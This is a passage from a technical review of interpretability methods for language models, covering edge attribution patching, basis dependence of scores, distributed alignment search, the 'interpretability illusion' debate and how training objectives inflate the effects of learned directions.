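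Summing absolute values over coordinates also makes the score depend on the axes. Depending on the rotation, the sum can be anywhere from the absolute value of the signed total to the product of the two vectors' lengths, including both limits.

| Difference and gradient | Total | Absolute sum, standard basis | Smallest possible | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
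| (3, 0) and (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (4, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

This measure ranks the edge in the second row above the edge in the third row in the standard basis, but below it after a 45-degree rotation. *Beyond Patching* scores a node by adding up the absolute totals of several edges. A rotation doesn't change that score because it doesn't change any edge's total.

Rankings of single dimensions have the same weakness. When Mueller and colleagues compared nodes with edges in the MIB benchmark, they scored individual coordinates, and this scoring could have produced different circuits in another basis. The standard basis is less arbitrary for the hidden neurons of an MLP, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such step, so there is less reason to treat a single coordinate there as a natural unit.

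### How much one direction can contribute

Suppose a researcher patches only the part of an edge that lies along a unit vector $u$. To first order, the effect is $(u^{\top}d)(u^{\top}g)$, where $u^{\top}d$ is how far the inputs move the activation along $u$ and $u^{\top}g$ is how strongly the metric responds to movement along $u$.

Let $\theta$ be the angle between $d$ and $g$, and let $u$ lie in their plane at an angle $\varphi$ from $d$. The effect is then

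$$\|d\|\,\|g\|\cos\varphi\,\cos(\theta-\varphi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d^{\top}g + \|d\|\,\|g\|\cos(2\varphi-\theta)\big)$$

The last cosine can take any value from −1 to 1, so the effect of one direction for a single pair of inputs ranges from

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(d^{\top}g - \|d\|\,\|g\|\big) \quad\text{to}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d^{\top}g + \|d\|\,\|g\|\big)$$

A direction that points partly out of the plane has a smaller effect of the same sign, so its effect stays within this range. The largest effect comes from the direction halfway between $d$ and $g$.

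For the edge with four equal terms, the range is 0 to 4, and no direction has more effect than the whole edge because the difference and the gradient point the same way. For the edge with a total of 0, the range is −2 to 2, and the 45-degree rotation reaches both ends. When the total is positive, the strongest direction has $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\cos\theta)$ times the effect of the whole vector, which is 1.5 times when $\theta$ is 60 degrees and 3.4 times when it is 80 degrees.

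Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove this range and a more general result. If perpendicular parts $p_1, \dots, p_k$ together make up the difference $d$, their first-order effects add up to that of the whole:

$$d^{\top}g = p_1^{\top}g + \dots + p_k^{\top}g$$

A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the remaining parts have a negative combined effect, meaning that patching them together moves the output back. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved this for patches to the residual stream at one location, and checked their first-order statements with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The same algebra applies to the vector that an edge carries.

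A direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector without isolating the relevant information more cleanly. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a small example in which the inputs differ by (1, 0) and the gradient is (1, 1). Patching the whole vector has an effect of 1, and so does patching along the first axis, which contains everything that differs between the inputs. Patching along the direction halfway between the difference and the gradient has an effect of 1.21, and patching along the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.21. The halfway patch has a larger effect because it also moves the second coordinate by 0.35, although the inputs don't differ there.

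This also means that a whole-edge EAP score can differ greatly from the effect of the strongest direction. EAP estimates the sum of all the parts, whereas a method that searches for a large effect will tend towards the top of the range, which can be far from zero even when EAP correctly scores the edge at 0.

### Averages over many prompts

Researchers average edge scores over many input pairs, with the same direction $u$ for every pair. The average effect of $u$ is $u^{\top}Mu$, where $M$ is the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}(g d^{\top} + d g^{\top})$ over the pairs. Depending on $u$, this effect ranges from the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ to the largest. The average effect of the whole vector is the sum of all the eigenvalues, and the average effect of a $k$-dimensional subspace is at most the sum of the $k$ largest eigenvalues.

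The strongest single direction may no longer match the effect of the whole patch. Suppose the difference and the gradient are both (1, 0) for one pair and both (0, 1) for another. The whole patch has an effect of 1 on each pair, but any single direction has an average effect of 0.5. The information takes up two dimensions, so a one-dimensional patch misses half of it. A single direction can therefore either understate or overstate an edge's contribution.

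Chormai and colleagues had already used the leading eigenvectors of essentially the same matrix to find directions that matter to an image classifier's decision. To test the directions, they removed image patches, starting with those an explanation marked as most important, and measured how fast the classifier's score fell. On one network, explanations restricted to the single best direction scored better than explanations from the whole activation (5.36 against 5.97, lower is better). Chormai and colleagues suggest that the full activation contains opposing signals that conceal some relevant features. This is at most weak evidence of cancellation, because the best direction did better than the whole activation in only two of six set-ups, and in the second the gain was only 0.07.

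### When the parts stop adding up

Additivity holds for first-order effects. Exact effects can depart from it, because one part of a vector may change how the network responds to another. If $d$ splits into perpendicular parts $p$ and $q$, then up to second order

$$s(p + q) = s(p) + s(q) - p^{\top}Hq$$

where $s$ is the exact score and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric at the clean input. *When Attribution Patching Lies* describes the same kind of cross term for several components patched together, and points out that measuring all of them would take a number of extra computations that grows with the square of the number of components.

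For example, suppose $M = a_1a_2$, and the activation is (1, 1) on the clean input and (0, 0) on the counterfactual input. The table gives the effect of patching each coordinate alone, before and after a 45-degree rotation.

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Sum of the two | Both patched together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, standard basis | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Exact, rotated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
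| EAP, standard basis | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| EAP, rotated | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The exact effect of the whole vector is 1 in both bases, as the proof requires. But the separately measured effects add up to 2 in one basis and 1 in the other. EAP's terms always add up to its total, which here is twice the true effect in both bases.

EAP-IG over activations gives the correct total here. It assigns 0.5 to each standard coordinate, and 1 and 0 to the rotated coordinates. Like conductance scores, these are shares of the effect of the whole patch.

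Attention can produce much larger departures. The range formula also applies to a head's attention score for a token, with the gradient of that score in place of $g$. Suppose the score is 5 below that of the only competing token, and the whole patch doesn't change it. If the product of the two lengths is 12, some single direction raises the score by 6. The first-order estimate then misses most of the rise in the token's weight, just as it missed most of the fall in the earlier example of saturated attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that directions trained for a large effect exceeded the first-order maximum at 4,894 of the 18,221 locations they mapped, mostly through attention. The range is therefore only a rough guide inside a network.

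### What can "hidden" mean?

A researcher who finds a strong direction on an edge with a low score may want to say that the standard basis hid a contribution. That claim could mean three things, each with different consequences for the circuit.

An edge's contribution may be spread over many coordinates, as with the four equal terms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives this as the reason for patching rotated subspaces, since replacing chosen neurons works best when each variable has its own neurons. A spread-out contribution is hard to see in single coordinates, but the edge's total already includes all of it, so rotation doesn't improve a ranking of whole edges.

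The contribution may be cancelled, meaning that two parts of the vector affect the output in opposite directions in ordinary runs. Or it may be inactive, meaning that the model would respond to a change along some direction, but the task's inputs never produce that change. The second numerical case fits both descriptions, depending on the basis. It is inactive in the standard basis, where one coordinate varies but has no effect and the other would have an effect but never varies. It is cancelled in the rotated basis, where two parts vary and have opposite effects on the output.

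| Meaning | Whole edge | Strong direction | Remaining part | Ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 4 | 4 | 0 | Many coordinates each add a little |
| Cancelled | 0 | +2 | −2 | Two active parts oppose each other |
| Inactive | 0 | +2 | −2 | The inputs never use the direction that has an effect |

Patching the remaining part is therefore enough to recognise a spread-out contribution, but it can't tell a cancelled one from an inactive one.

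*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a tiny network that shows how severe the ambiguity can be. The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The third value appears to carry the signal, and patching it from another input changes the output to that input's output. Patching along (1, 1, 0) has the same effect, although the first value has no influence on the output and the second is always 0. Since these two perpendicular directions each have the full effect, the remaining one, (1, −1, 0), must have the opposite effect. Makelov and colleagues then rotate the hidden layer so that (1, 1, 0) becomes an axis. In the new coordinates, that axis carries the whole signal and the other two look irrelevant.

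In GPT-2 small, an MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the layer-8 MLP and showed that patching it reduced the logit difference on the indirect object task by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the reduction was only 13.5%. The patch depended heavily on variation that has no effect in ordinary runs. They also recommend checking how much the activations vary along the remaining part, since little variation suggests that it is normally inactive.

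They admit that two cancelling parts could produce the same results, but they consider inactivity more likely. This is partly because they found similar directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, and training can't have arranged a cancellation in random weights. Their other argument, that strong features seem unlikely to cancel almost exactly, is weaker, since some whole heads in GPT-2 small are known to make the right answer less likely.

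A more direct test for cancellation would hold part of the later network fixed. In the second numerical case, the gradient (0, 1) could be the sum of (0.5, 0.5) from one later neuron and (−0.5, 0.5) from another. Patching the whole edge would then have an effect of +2 through the first neuron and −2 through the second. Holding the second neuron at its clean value would reveal the +2 effect without any rotation. If everything later in the network responds only to the second coordinate, no such test will reveal an effect, and the edge's score of 0 is correct for these inputs.

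## How are subspaces learned, and what have they located?

The vectors in those examples had two or three coordinates, so the direction that mattered was easy to spot. Activations in a language model have hundreds or thousands, so researchers usually learn the direction through training. The best-known method is distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023).

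### Distributed alignment search

The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that might explain the model's behaviour and picks one of its intermediate variables. For subject-verb agreement, the variable could be whether the subject is plural. DAS then looks for a subspace at one location in the network that affects the output as this variable would:

1. Choose a base input and a source input, which correspond to the clean and counterfactual inputs in earlier sections.
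2. Run the model on both and record the activation vector at the chosen location.
3. Rotate both vectors, and replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector.
4. Rotate the result back and let the model finish its run on the base input.
5. Work out what the algorithm would output on the base input if its variable took the source's value, and adjust the rotation to make the model's output more like it.

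Training repeats these steps over many pairs and changes only the rotation, never the model's weights. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations, the patched activation is

$$\tilde{h} = Q^{\top}\big[(I - S_k)\,Qh_b + S_k\,Qh_s\big] = h_b + UU^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

where $Q$ is the rotation, $S_k$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and the columns of $U$ are the first $k$ rows of $Q$. Training minimises the average of $-\log p(y^* \mid b, \tilde{h})$, where $y^*$ is the output that the algorithm predicts. Since only $U$ matters, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, save computation by training just those $k$ vectors. For one direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, that means 4,096 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

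Geiger and colleagues show why a rotation may be necessary with a tiny network that computes AND. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and a positive output means "true":

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2, \qquad O = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

Only the input (1, 1) gives a positive output, 0.08, so the network is right on all four inputs. The hypothesised algorithm stores $x_1$ in a variable, then combines it with $x_2$. If the base is (0, 1) and the variable takes the value 1 from a source, the algorithm returns "true", whatever the source's second input. The table shows the network's output for two such sources and, for each patch, how often the network agrees with the algorithm across all 16 pairs of base and source.

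| Part replaced | Source (1, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | −0.26 (false) | 0.08 (true) | 15 of 16 |
| $h_2$ | −0.86 (false) | −1.80 (false) | 11 of 16 |
| Whole vector | 0.08 (true) | −0.52 (false) | 12 of 16 |
| First rotated coordinate | 0.08 (true) | 0.08 (true) | 16 of 16 |

Each hidden value mixes the two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and replacing the whole vector copies both from the source. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees, so that the first axis points along (0.94, 0.34), makes the new coordinates equal to $x_1$ and $x_2$. A patch can then change one input without changing the other.

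The last column, written as a fraction, is the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of pairs on which the patched model's output equals } y^*}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

The accuracy is 100% for the rotated coordinate and 94% for $h_1$. But these figures mean little without a control, because the algorithm predicts "false" for 12 of the 16 pairs and a network that always answered "false" would score 75%.

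Even a perfect score does not show what the subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% with a language model that they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They were looking for a variable that represents the relation between the two words, but the subspace split into separate representations of each word. In a network trained to compare two pairs of objects, however, the subspaces for "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" did not split into representations of the individual objects.

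### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS needs a value for $k$, and trying every possible value would require thousands of training runs at each location. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, avoid this with Boundless DAS, which trains the size together with the rotation. Each variable gets a block of rotated coordinates, and coordinate $i$ belongs to the block between boundaries $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$ with weight

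$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_j}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A coordinate with a weight of 0.6 takes 60% of its value from the source and 40% from the base.

Partial swaps let gradient descent move the boundaries. Suppose the upper boundary is 2.5 and the lower one is far enough away to ignore. With $\beta = 1$, coordinates 1 to 4 have weights of 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. Training gradually reduces $\beta$, and at 0.1 the weights are almost exactly 1, 1, 0 and 0. After training, the method rounds the weights, which gives $k = 2$.

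Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied this method to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asked it to say "yes" only if an item's price lay between two amounts, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers compared four hypotheses about how it did this. Two involved checking the price against the boundaries, such as whether it exceeds the lower amount, and these reached about 85% accuracy or more at their best locations. The other two, based on the interval's midpoint or on the interval as a single unit, peaked at around 72%.

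The random-rotation controls scored about 50% for the boundary hypotheses and 60% for the rejected ones. The boundary hypotheses are clearly the better account, but even the rejected hypotheses beat their controls by about 12 points, so beating a random rotation is weak evidence for a hypothesis.

### Does the rotation help?

Researchers test whether DAS benefits from its rotation by comparing it with a mask trained on the standard basis. Both are trained on the outputs that a hypothesis predicts, but the mask can only select which standard coordinates to swap.

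*RAVEL* is an early benchmark of this kind, built on facts such as a city's continent and language. Copying the continent subspace from "Tokyo" into "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French. Huang and colleagues score each method by averaging its success rates at changing the chosen attribute and at leaving the others alone. They tested Llama 2 7B on new entities and on new prompts.

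| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Masked standard dimensions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Masked standard dimensions, trained to protect other attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, trained to protect other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

With the same training objective, DAS beat the mask by 4.3 to 11.7 points. The objective mattered too. Ordinary DAS rewards only the intended change, and the subspace it found for a city's continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Adding a penalty for side effects helped, but didn't separate country from language or latitude from longitude. Larger subspaces generally changed the intended attribute more reliably, but also changed the others more often.

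The MIB benchmark later extended this comparison to newer models and more tasks. On multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues hypothesise that a model first computes the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Their prompt pairs change the answer's position, the choice letters, or both. Pairs that change both can distinguish the two variables. If the source's answer is in second place, swapping the position variable should produce the second letter in the base prompt's list, while swapping the answer variable should produce the source's letter.

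The table shows the interchange intervention accuracy on the easy set of ARC science questions, averaged over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents each activation with a few of many learned features.

| Method | Gemma-2, position | Gemma-2, answer letter | Llama-3.1, position | Llama-3.1, answer letter |
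|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 88 (94) | 74 (84) | 88 (99) |
| Masked standard dimensions | 63 (80) | 82 (99) | 69 (82) | 85 (100) |
| Masked principal components | 64 (81) | 78 (98) | 72 (83) | 84 (100) |
| Masked sparse autoencoder features | 54 (70) | 70 (89) | 55 (67) | 74 (94) |
| Whole vector | 43 (74) | 63 (100) | 47 (72) | 68 (100) |

DAS has the highest average in every column. Using principal components is also a rotation, but they scored about the same as the standard dimensions. Rotation alone therefore doesn't help much, and DAS's advantage depends on training the axes to fit the hypothesis. DAS also has more trainable parameters than a mask, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from better axes and how much from greater flexibility.

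At the best layer, masked standard dimensions beat DAS on the answer letter in both models. But patching the whole vector reaches 100% there, so success doesn't require special coordinates. This probably happens in a layer where the vector contains the chosen letter and little else that affects the answer. The position variable is a better test of separation, since patching the whole vector never exceeds 74% in Gemma-2. But in Llama-3.1, the best-layer results for the position variable differ by only two points (84 and 82).

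The results on other tasks are also mixed. On MIB's version of the city task, DAS scores 2 to 14 points higher than the mask at the best layer for all three attributes in both models. For the variable that records whether to carry a one in addition, the mask scores higher in Gemma-2 (43 against 35) and DAS scores higher in Llama-3.1 (65 against 58). Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma-2 results no better than chance and suggest that these models may have no such variable. The models may instead store it in a form that no rotation can isolate. Arad and colleagues report that one team in the 2025 shared task made significant gains in locating variables with low-dimensional and non-linear projections.

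### A learned direction in a circuit study

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used DAS twice to study subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. They patched whole heads at the last word before the verb and found that head 7 in layer 13 is mainly responsible for bringing the subject's number to that position.

They then looked for the MLP neurons that supply and use this signal. Most candidates came from relevance patching, and DAS helped add a few more. With DAS, they trained a one-dimensional subspace at every layer, at both the subject and the last word. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference between its singular and plural activations by the vector it writes to the residual stream. They then ranked neurons by how closely this product aligned with the next layer's learned direction.

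This gave 21 candidate neurons, and pruning three left 18, which form the circuit together with the head. Swapping the circuit's activations between singular and plural sentences moved the verb preference 83% of the way to its value on the other sentence. Swapping the activations of the head and all MLPs in the relevant layers and positions moved it 88% of the way, but involved about 6,000 times as many neurons.

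DAS may not have been essential to this result. All 18 neurons were also among the top 35 ranked by relevance patching, so a researcher could have started from that list and pruned it. But the learned directions add a second criterion for choosing a neuron, which is whether it writes along a direction that affects agreement.

Yao and colleagues also used DAS on the head itself, training a single direction in its 256-dimensional output. They compared this direction with the whole output and with the other 255 dimensions. The table shows how much of the verb preference was lost when they replaced each part with its mean, and how far the preference moved when they replaced each part with its value from the sentence of opposite number.

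| Part of the head's output | Replaced with mean | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 dimensions | 67% | 68% |
| Learned direction | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| Other 255 dimensions | −4.5% | −3.3% |

The effects of the two parts nearly add up to the effect of the whole head, and the other dimensions slightly oppose the learned direction. A nearly one-dimensional signal is plausible here because the variable has only two values.

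Other behaviours seem to need more dimensions. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026), a study of how models pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, trained a subspace with 73 of 4,096 dimensions. The paper reports that patching this subspace raised accuracy from 40.0% to 60.5%, while patching the other 4,023 dimensions left it at 40.0%. But accuracy can miss small effects because it changes only when an answer does.

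### From a location to an edge

A subspace found by DAS belongs to one location, so patching it can affect every later node, as node patching does, while an edge score concerns a single receiving node. To combine the two, a researcher could patch only the part of node $u$'s output that lies in the subspace, and only in the input of node $v$. To first order, that edge's score would be

$$\hat{s}_U(e) = d^{\top}UU^{\top}g_v$$

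where $d$ and $g_v$ are the same activation difference and gradient as in EAP. Once the subspaces exist, this would take no more passes through the model than EAP.

Suppose patching a learned direction in a head's output lowers the metric by 2, and the head has edges to two later nodes. The edges' scores within the subspace could be 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 3 and −1. The first-order effect of patching the output is the sum of these scores, so the DAS result is consistent with all three cases.

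Yao and colleagues measured effects along particular routes, but they used whole activations. In one test, they swapped a neuron's activation, then repeated the swap while holding the head's value input from that position at its original value. They took the drop in the effect as the share that passes through the head. They also found that the head's edge from the subject had about twice the effect of its edge from the preposition. Neither test used the learned direction, so the study doesn't show how much of the signal on these edges lies along it.

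A short literature search found no study that scores single edges within a trained subspace. Research on related questions usually covers one half of the problem:

- *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced the best-known circuit for indirect object identification, patches the path from a head to chosen later nodes, but replaces the head's whole output.
- Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that carries name positions from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. One of their candidates was the gradient of the name movers' attention scores, so the receiving heads defined the direction. They still patched it at a location, where other nodes could read it too.
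- *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) patches subspaces that it finds without a hypothesis, also at one layer and token position.

Tanyel and Ayvaz describe the closest approach, a test that patches a learned direction while holding the attention weights fixed. This separates the effect through those weights from the effect through the values the heads copy. It divides the paths into two large groups, each of which may contain many edges.

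Researchers who trained a separate subspace for each edge would also need to measure changes in logits, as edge attribution methods already do, instead of interchange intervention accuracy. Most edges have such small effects that patching one almost never changes the model's answer, so accuracy would be nearly useless for comparing subspaces on those edges.

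## Does a learned subspace reveal the network's own computation?

DAS is trained to find directions that change the output as a hypothesis predicts, but its training doesn't check whether the network uses those directions on ordinary inputs. A learned direction can therefore work well as an intervention and still be poor evidence of how the network does the task. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

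### Disconnected and dormant directions

Makelov and colleagues call the two parts of the inactive case described earlier "disconnected" and "dormant". The disconnected part varies between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and the dormant part would affect the output if it changed but has the same value on both inputs. Patching either part alone does nothing, but patching along a learned direction that combines them can change the output.

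Let $v_1$ be a disconnected direction and $v_2$ a dormant one, perpendicular to each other and both of length 1. The learned direction is $v = (v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt{2}$. As before, $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations, and $\delta = v_1^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$ is how far they differ along the disconnected direction. They don't differ along $v_2$, so patching $v$ gives

$$\tilde{h} = h_b + \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = h_b + \frac{\delta}{2}\,v_1 + \frac{\delta}{2}\,v_2$$

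If the next step multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$, the term with $v_1$ vanishes:

$$W\tilde{h} = Wh_b + \frac{\delta}{2}\,Wv_2$$

The remaining term comes entirely from the dormant direction. An equal mixture of the two parts has the largest effect, as the range formula implies.

### The MLP in layer 8

Their main example is the layer-8 MLP direction in GPT-2 small mentioned earlier. This MLP sits between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the name position to avoid, and the name mover heads, which read that signal. The original study of the circuit found no significant contribution from the MLP.

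They trained one DAS direction on the MLP's hidden neurons and another on the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last word. The test sentences used new names, objects and places and a new template. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed, with the share of answers that flipped to the wrong name in brackets. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

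| Part replaced | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Its connected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Its disconnected part | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

The learned patch lowers the logit difference, but replacing the whole MLP activation, which copies everything the patch copies and more, slightly raises it. The direction's connected and disconnected parts have lengths of 0.75 and 0.65, close to the equal mixture that the algebra predicts (0.71 each). A 100-dimensional subspace behaved similarly, removing 62% of the logit difference, so the problem isn't caused by using only one dimension.

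In the residual stream, the learned direction keeps most of its effect without its disconnected part. The split between connected and disconnected parts is only approximate there, because every direction in the stream is read by at least one later head. Makelov and colleagues therefore counted a direction as connected if the name movers' queries read it, which explains why the "disconnected" part still removes 13.9%.

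They expect to find similar directions in any MLP that lies between two communicating parts of a network, because the MLP's neurons pick up the passing signal and its output matrix can write in almost any direction. Their test with random MLP weights, mentioned earlier, supports this. When they added the change produced by patching the random MLP to the real MLP's output, the logit difference fell even more than with the original direction. The effect must therefore come mostly from the MLP's position in the network rather than from anything the MLP learned.

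### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that ordinary inputs also cause variation that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. It would then be normal for the direction to lose some of its effect when that part is removed.

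They demonstrate this on the tiny network from earlier, which turns $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The direction of the third value, (0, 0, 1), has a connected part of (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching (0, 0, 1) changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching with the connected part changes it only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the effect. The good direction therefore seems to fail the test.

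But this result depends on a vector shorter than 1. Patching a subspace requires a unit vector, and rescaling the connected part to length 1 brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues claim in a footnote that rescaling would increase the loss, but this claim seems to be mistaken. Their broader doubt about the test is still justified, because the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0) also passes once its connected part has length 1. This network's output is a single number, so only one direction is connected, and patching it always gives the full effect. The test is more informative for the MLP in GPT-2 small, which has 768 connected dimensions.

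Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. The logit difference can fall by a large fraction without changing the answer. For example, if the probabilities of the two names shift from 50.5% and 49.5% to 50.25% and 49.75%, the logit difference falls by half. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually share a task, so one component can matter without flipping the answer by itself. For circuit edges, their argument is more convincing, because a single edge rarely flips an answer.

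In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate MLP direction for each pair of facts in GPT-2 XL and tested it on the same pair. Another objection is that such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, which it could do without representing anything general about how the model recalls facts. This objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the indirect object experiment, which tested on new sentences.

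In their reply, Wu and colleagues report experiments that mostly agree with the original ones about where the name position is stored. A direction learned in the residual stream after layer 8 flipped about 70% of answers, while one learned in the MLP flipped 4%. Single directions trained on individual layer-8 heads flipped none, even for the S-inhibition heads. Wu and colleagues conclude that the heads carry the signal jointly, so a learned subspace on a single head's edge could miss it.

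They would treat a well-supported case of this effect as evidence of "latent causal structure". That is reasonable if the question is what the network could do after an intervention. But a circuit is supposed to explain what the network does on its task inputs, and the −8% from the whole MLP is the best evidence about that on either side. It doesn't depend on how the direction is split into parts. Cancellation inside the MLP could also produce the −8%, though the random-weight result counts against that explanation.

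### How much can a flexible map fit?

DAS can only rotate an activation before swapping coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens without this restriction. They allow any reversible function as the map and prove that it can then align any algorithm for a task with any network, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
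- No layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, an activation that identifies its input also determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. An unrestricted map can then send each combination of swapped values to some activation that produces the required output. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that training on limited data would find such a map.

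In practice, training often found a map between the network and the hypothesised variable. One study replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and tested it on the indirect object task in Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters, with the order of the names as the variable. Interchange intervention accuracy was close to 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In Pythia-410M, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. These figures come from held-out examples, so testing on new pairs would not have exposed the problem.

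By contrast, a rotation, which is a linear map, came close to perfect accuracy in the same model only at the end of training, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. On a separate task with a small network, linear maps located two hypothesised variables much better in the early layers than in the last one, while the flexible map located them in every layer.

The theorem therefore implies that a high score means little unless something limits the map, but not that a rotation can fit anything. Choosing rotations is one such limit, and it assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions. The results can still be misleading, since the direction in the layer-8 MLP is linear. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues also observed linear maps with higher accuracy than the network itself.

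### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how often, and by how much, patching a learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state at the same location. They call these larger effects inflated. They measure effects in units of the total effect, which is the change in the log odds between two answers when the source input entirely replaces the base input.

The study began at the readout, which is the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. Everything that determines the next word passes through this vector, so patching all of it gives exactly the total effect. The study covered 14 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and 90 tasks, including grammar, sentiment, facts about cities and indirect objects. Excluding combinations of model and task with too few test pairs or no clear total effect left 1,168.

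In one task, the model gives a verdict on a film after the text "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the effect of a single direction trained with cross-entropy, the usual DAS loss, was 2.98 times the total effect. This ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 across the six smallest models. Over all tasks, each model's median ratio was between 1.64 and 3.00, and the effect was significantly inflated in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations.

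Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the loss and trained again from the same starting directions. With a squared-error loss whose target was each pair's total effect, the learned effect was typically within 3% of the total effect. With CDAS, a variant of DAS trained to match the source run's whole distribution over next words, the median for each model was between 0.91 and 1.06.

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable, so it rewards a direction for overshooting the total effect, while squared error penalises overshooting. Training a direction to match the total effect will tend to produce an effect close to it, so the squared-error result doesn't show that its direction represents the variable better. But if changing the loss alone can roughly double or triple the effect, the size of the effect is poor evidence about the network.

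A single direction can overshoot by a lot because the mean change in the activation and the direction that affects the answer were typically about 80 degrees apart. At that angle, by the range formula, a single direction can have more than three times the effect of the whole vector.

An opposing signal in the inputs could also have made the whole-state effect look too small. In several grammar tasks, the subject's noun changed along with its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". On new pairs that changed only the number, cross-entropy DAS was inflated in all 84 combinations of model and task, by about as much as before. Changing the noun but not its number had no effect on average.

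### Effects where whole-state patching has none

Inside the network, the whole-state effect varies by location and has to be measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in the six smallest models, at every second layer and at the last token of each part of the sentence. Cross-entropy DAS was significantly inflated at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations that the change of input could reach.

The table gives examples from Qwen2.5-0.5B, as multiples of the total effect. Some of a location's effect may appear only when another part of the sentence also changes, so the whole-state figures come from patching the location alone or with one other part, whichever gave the location the larger effect. The last column shows results with all later attention weights held at their values from the base run.

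| Location | Whole-state effect | Learned effect | Learned effect, attention held |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| "very", layer 12 (another sentence) | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

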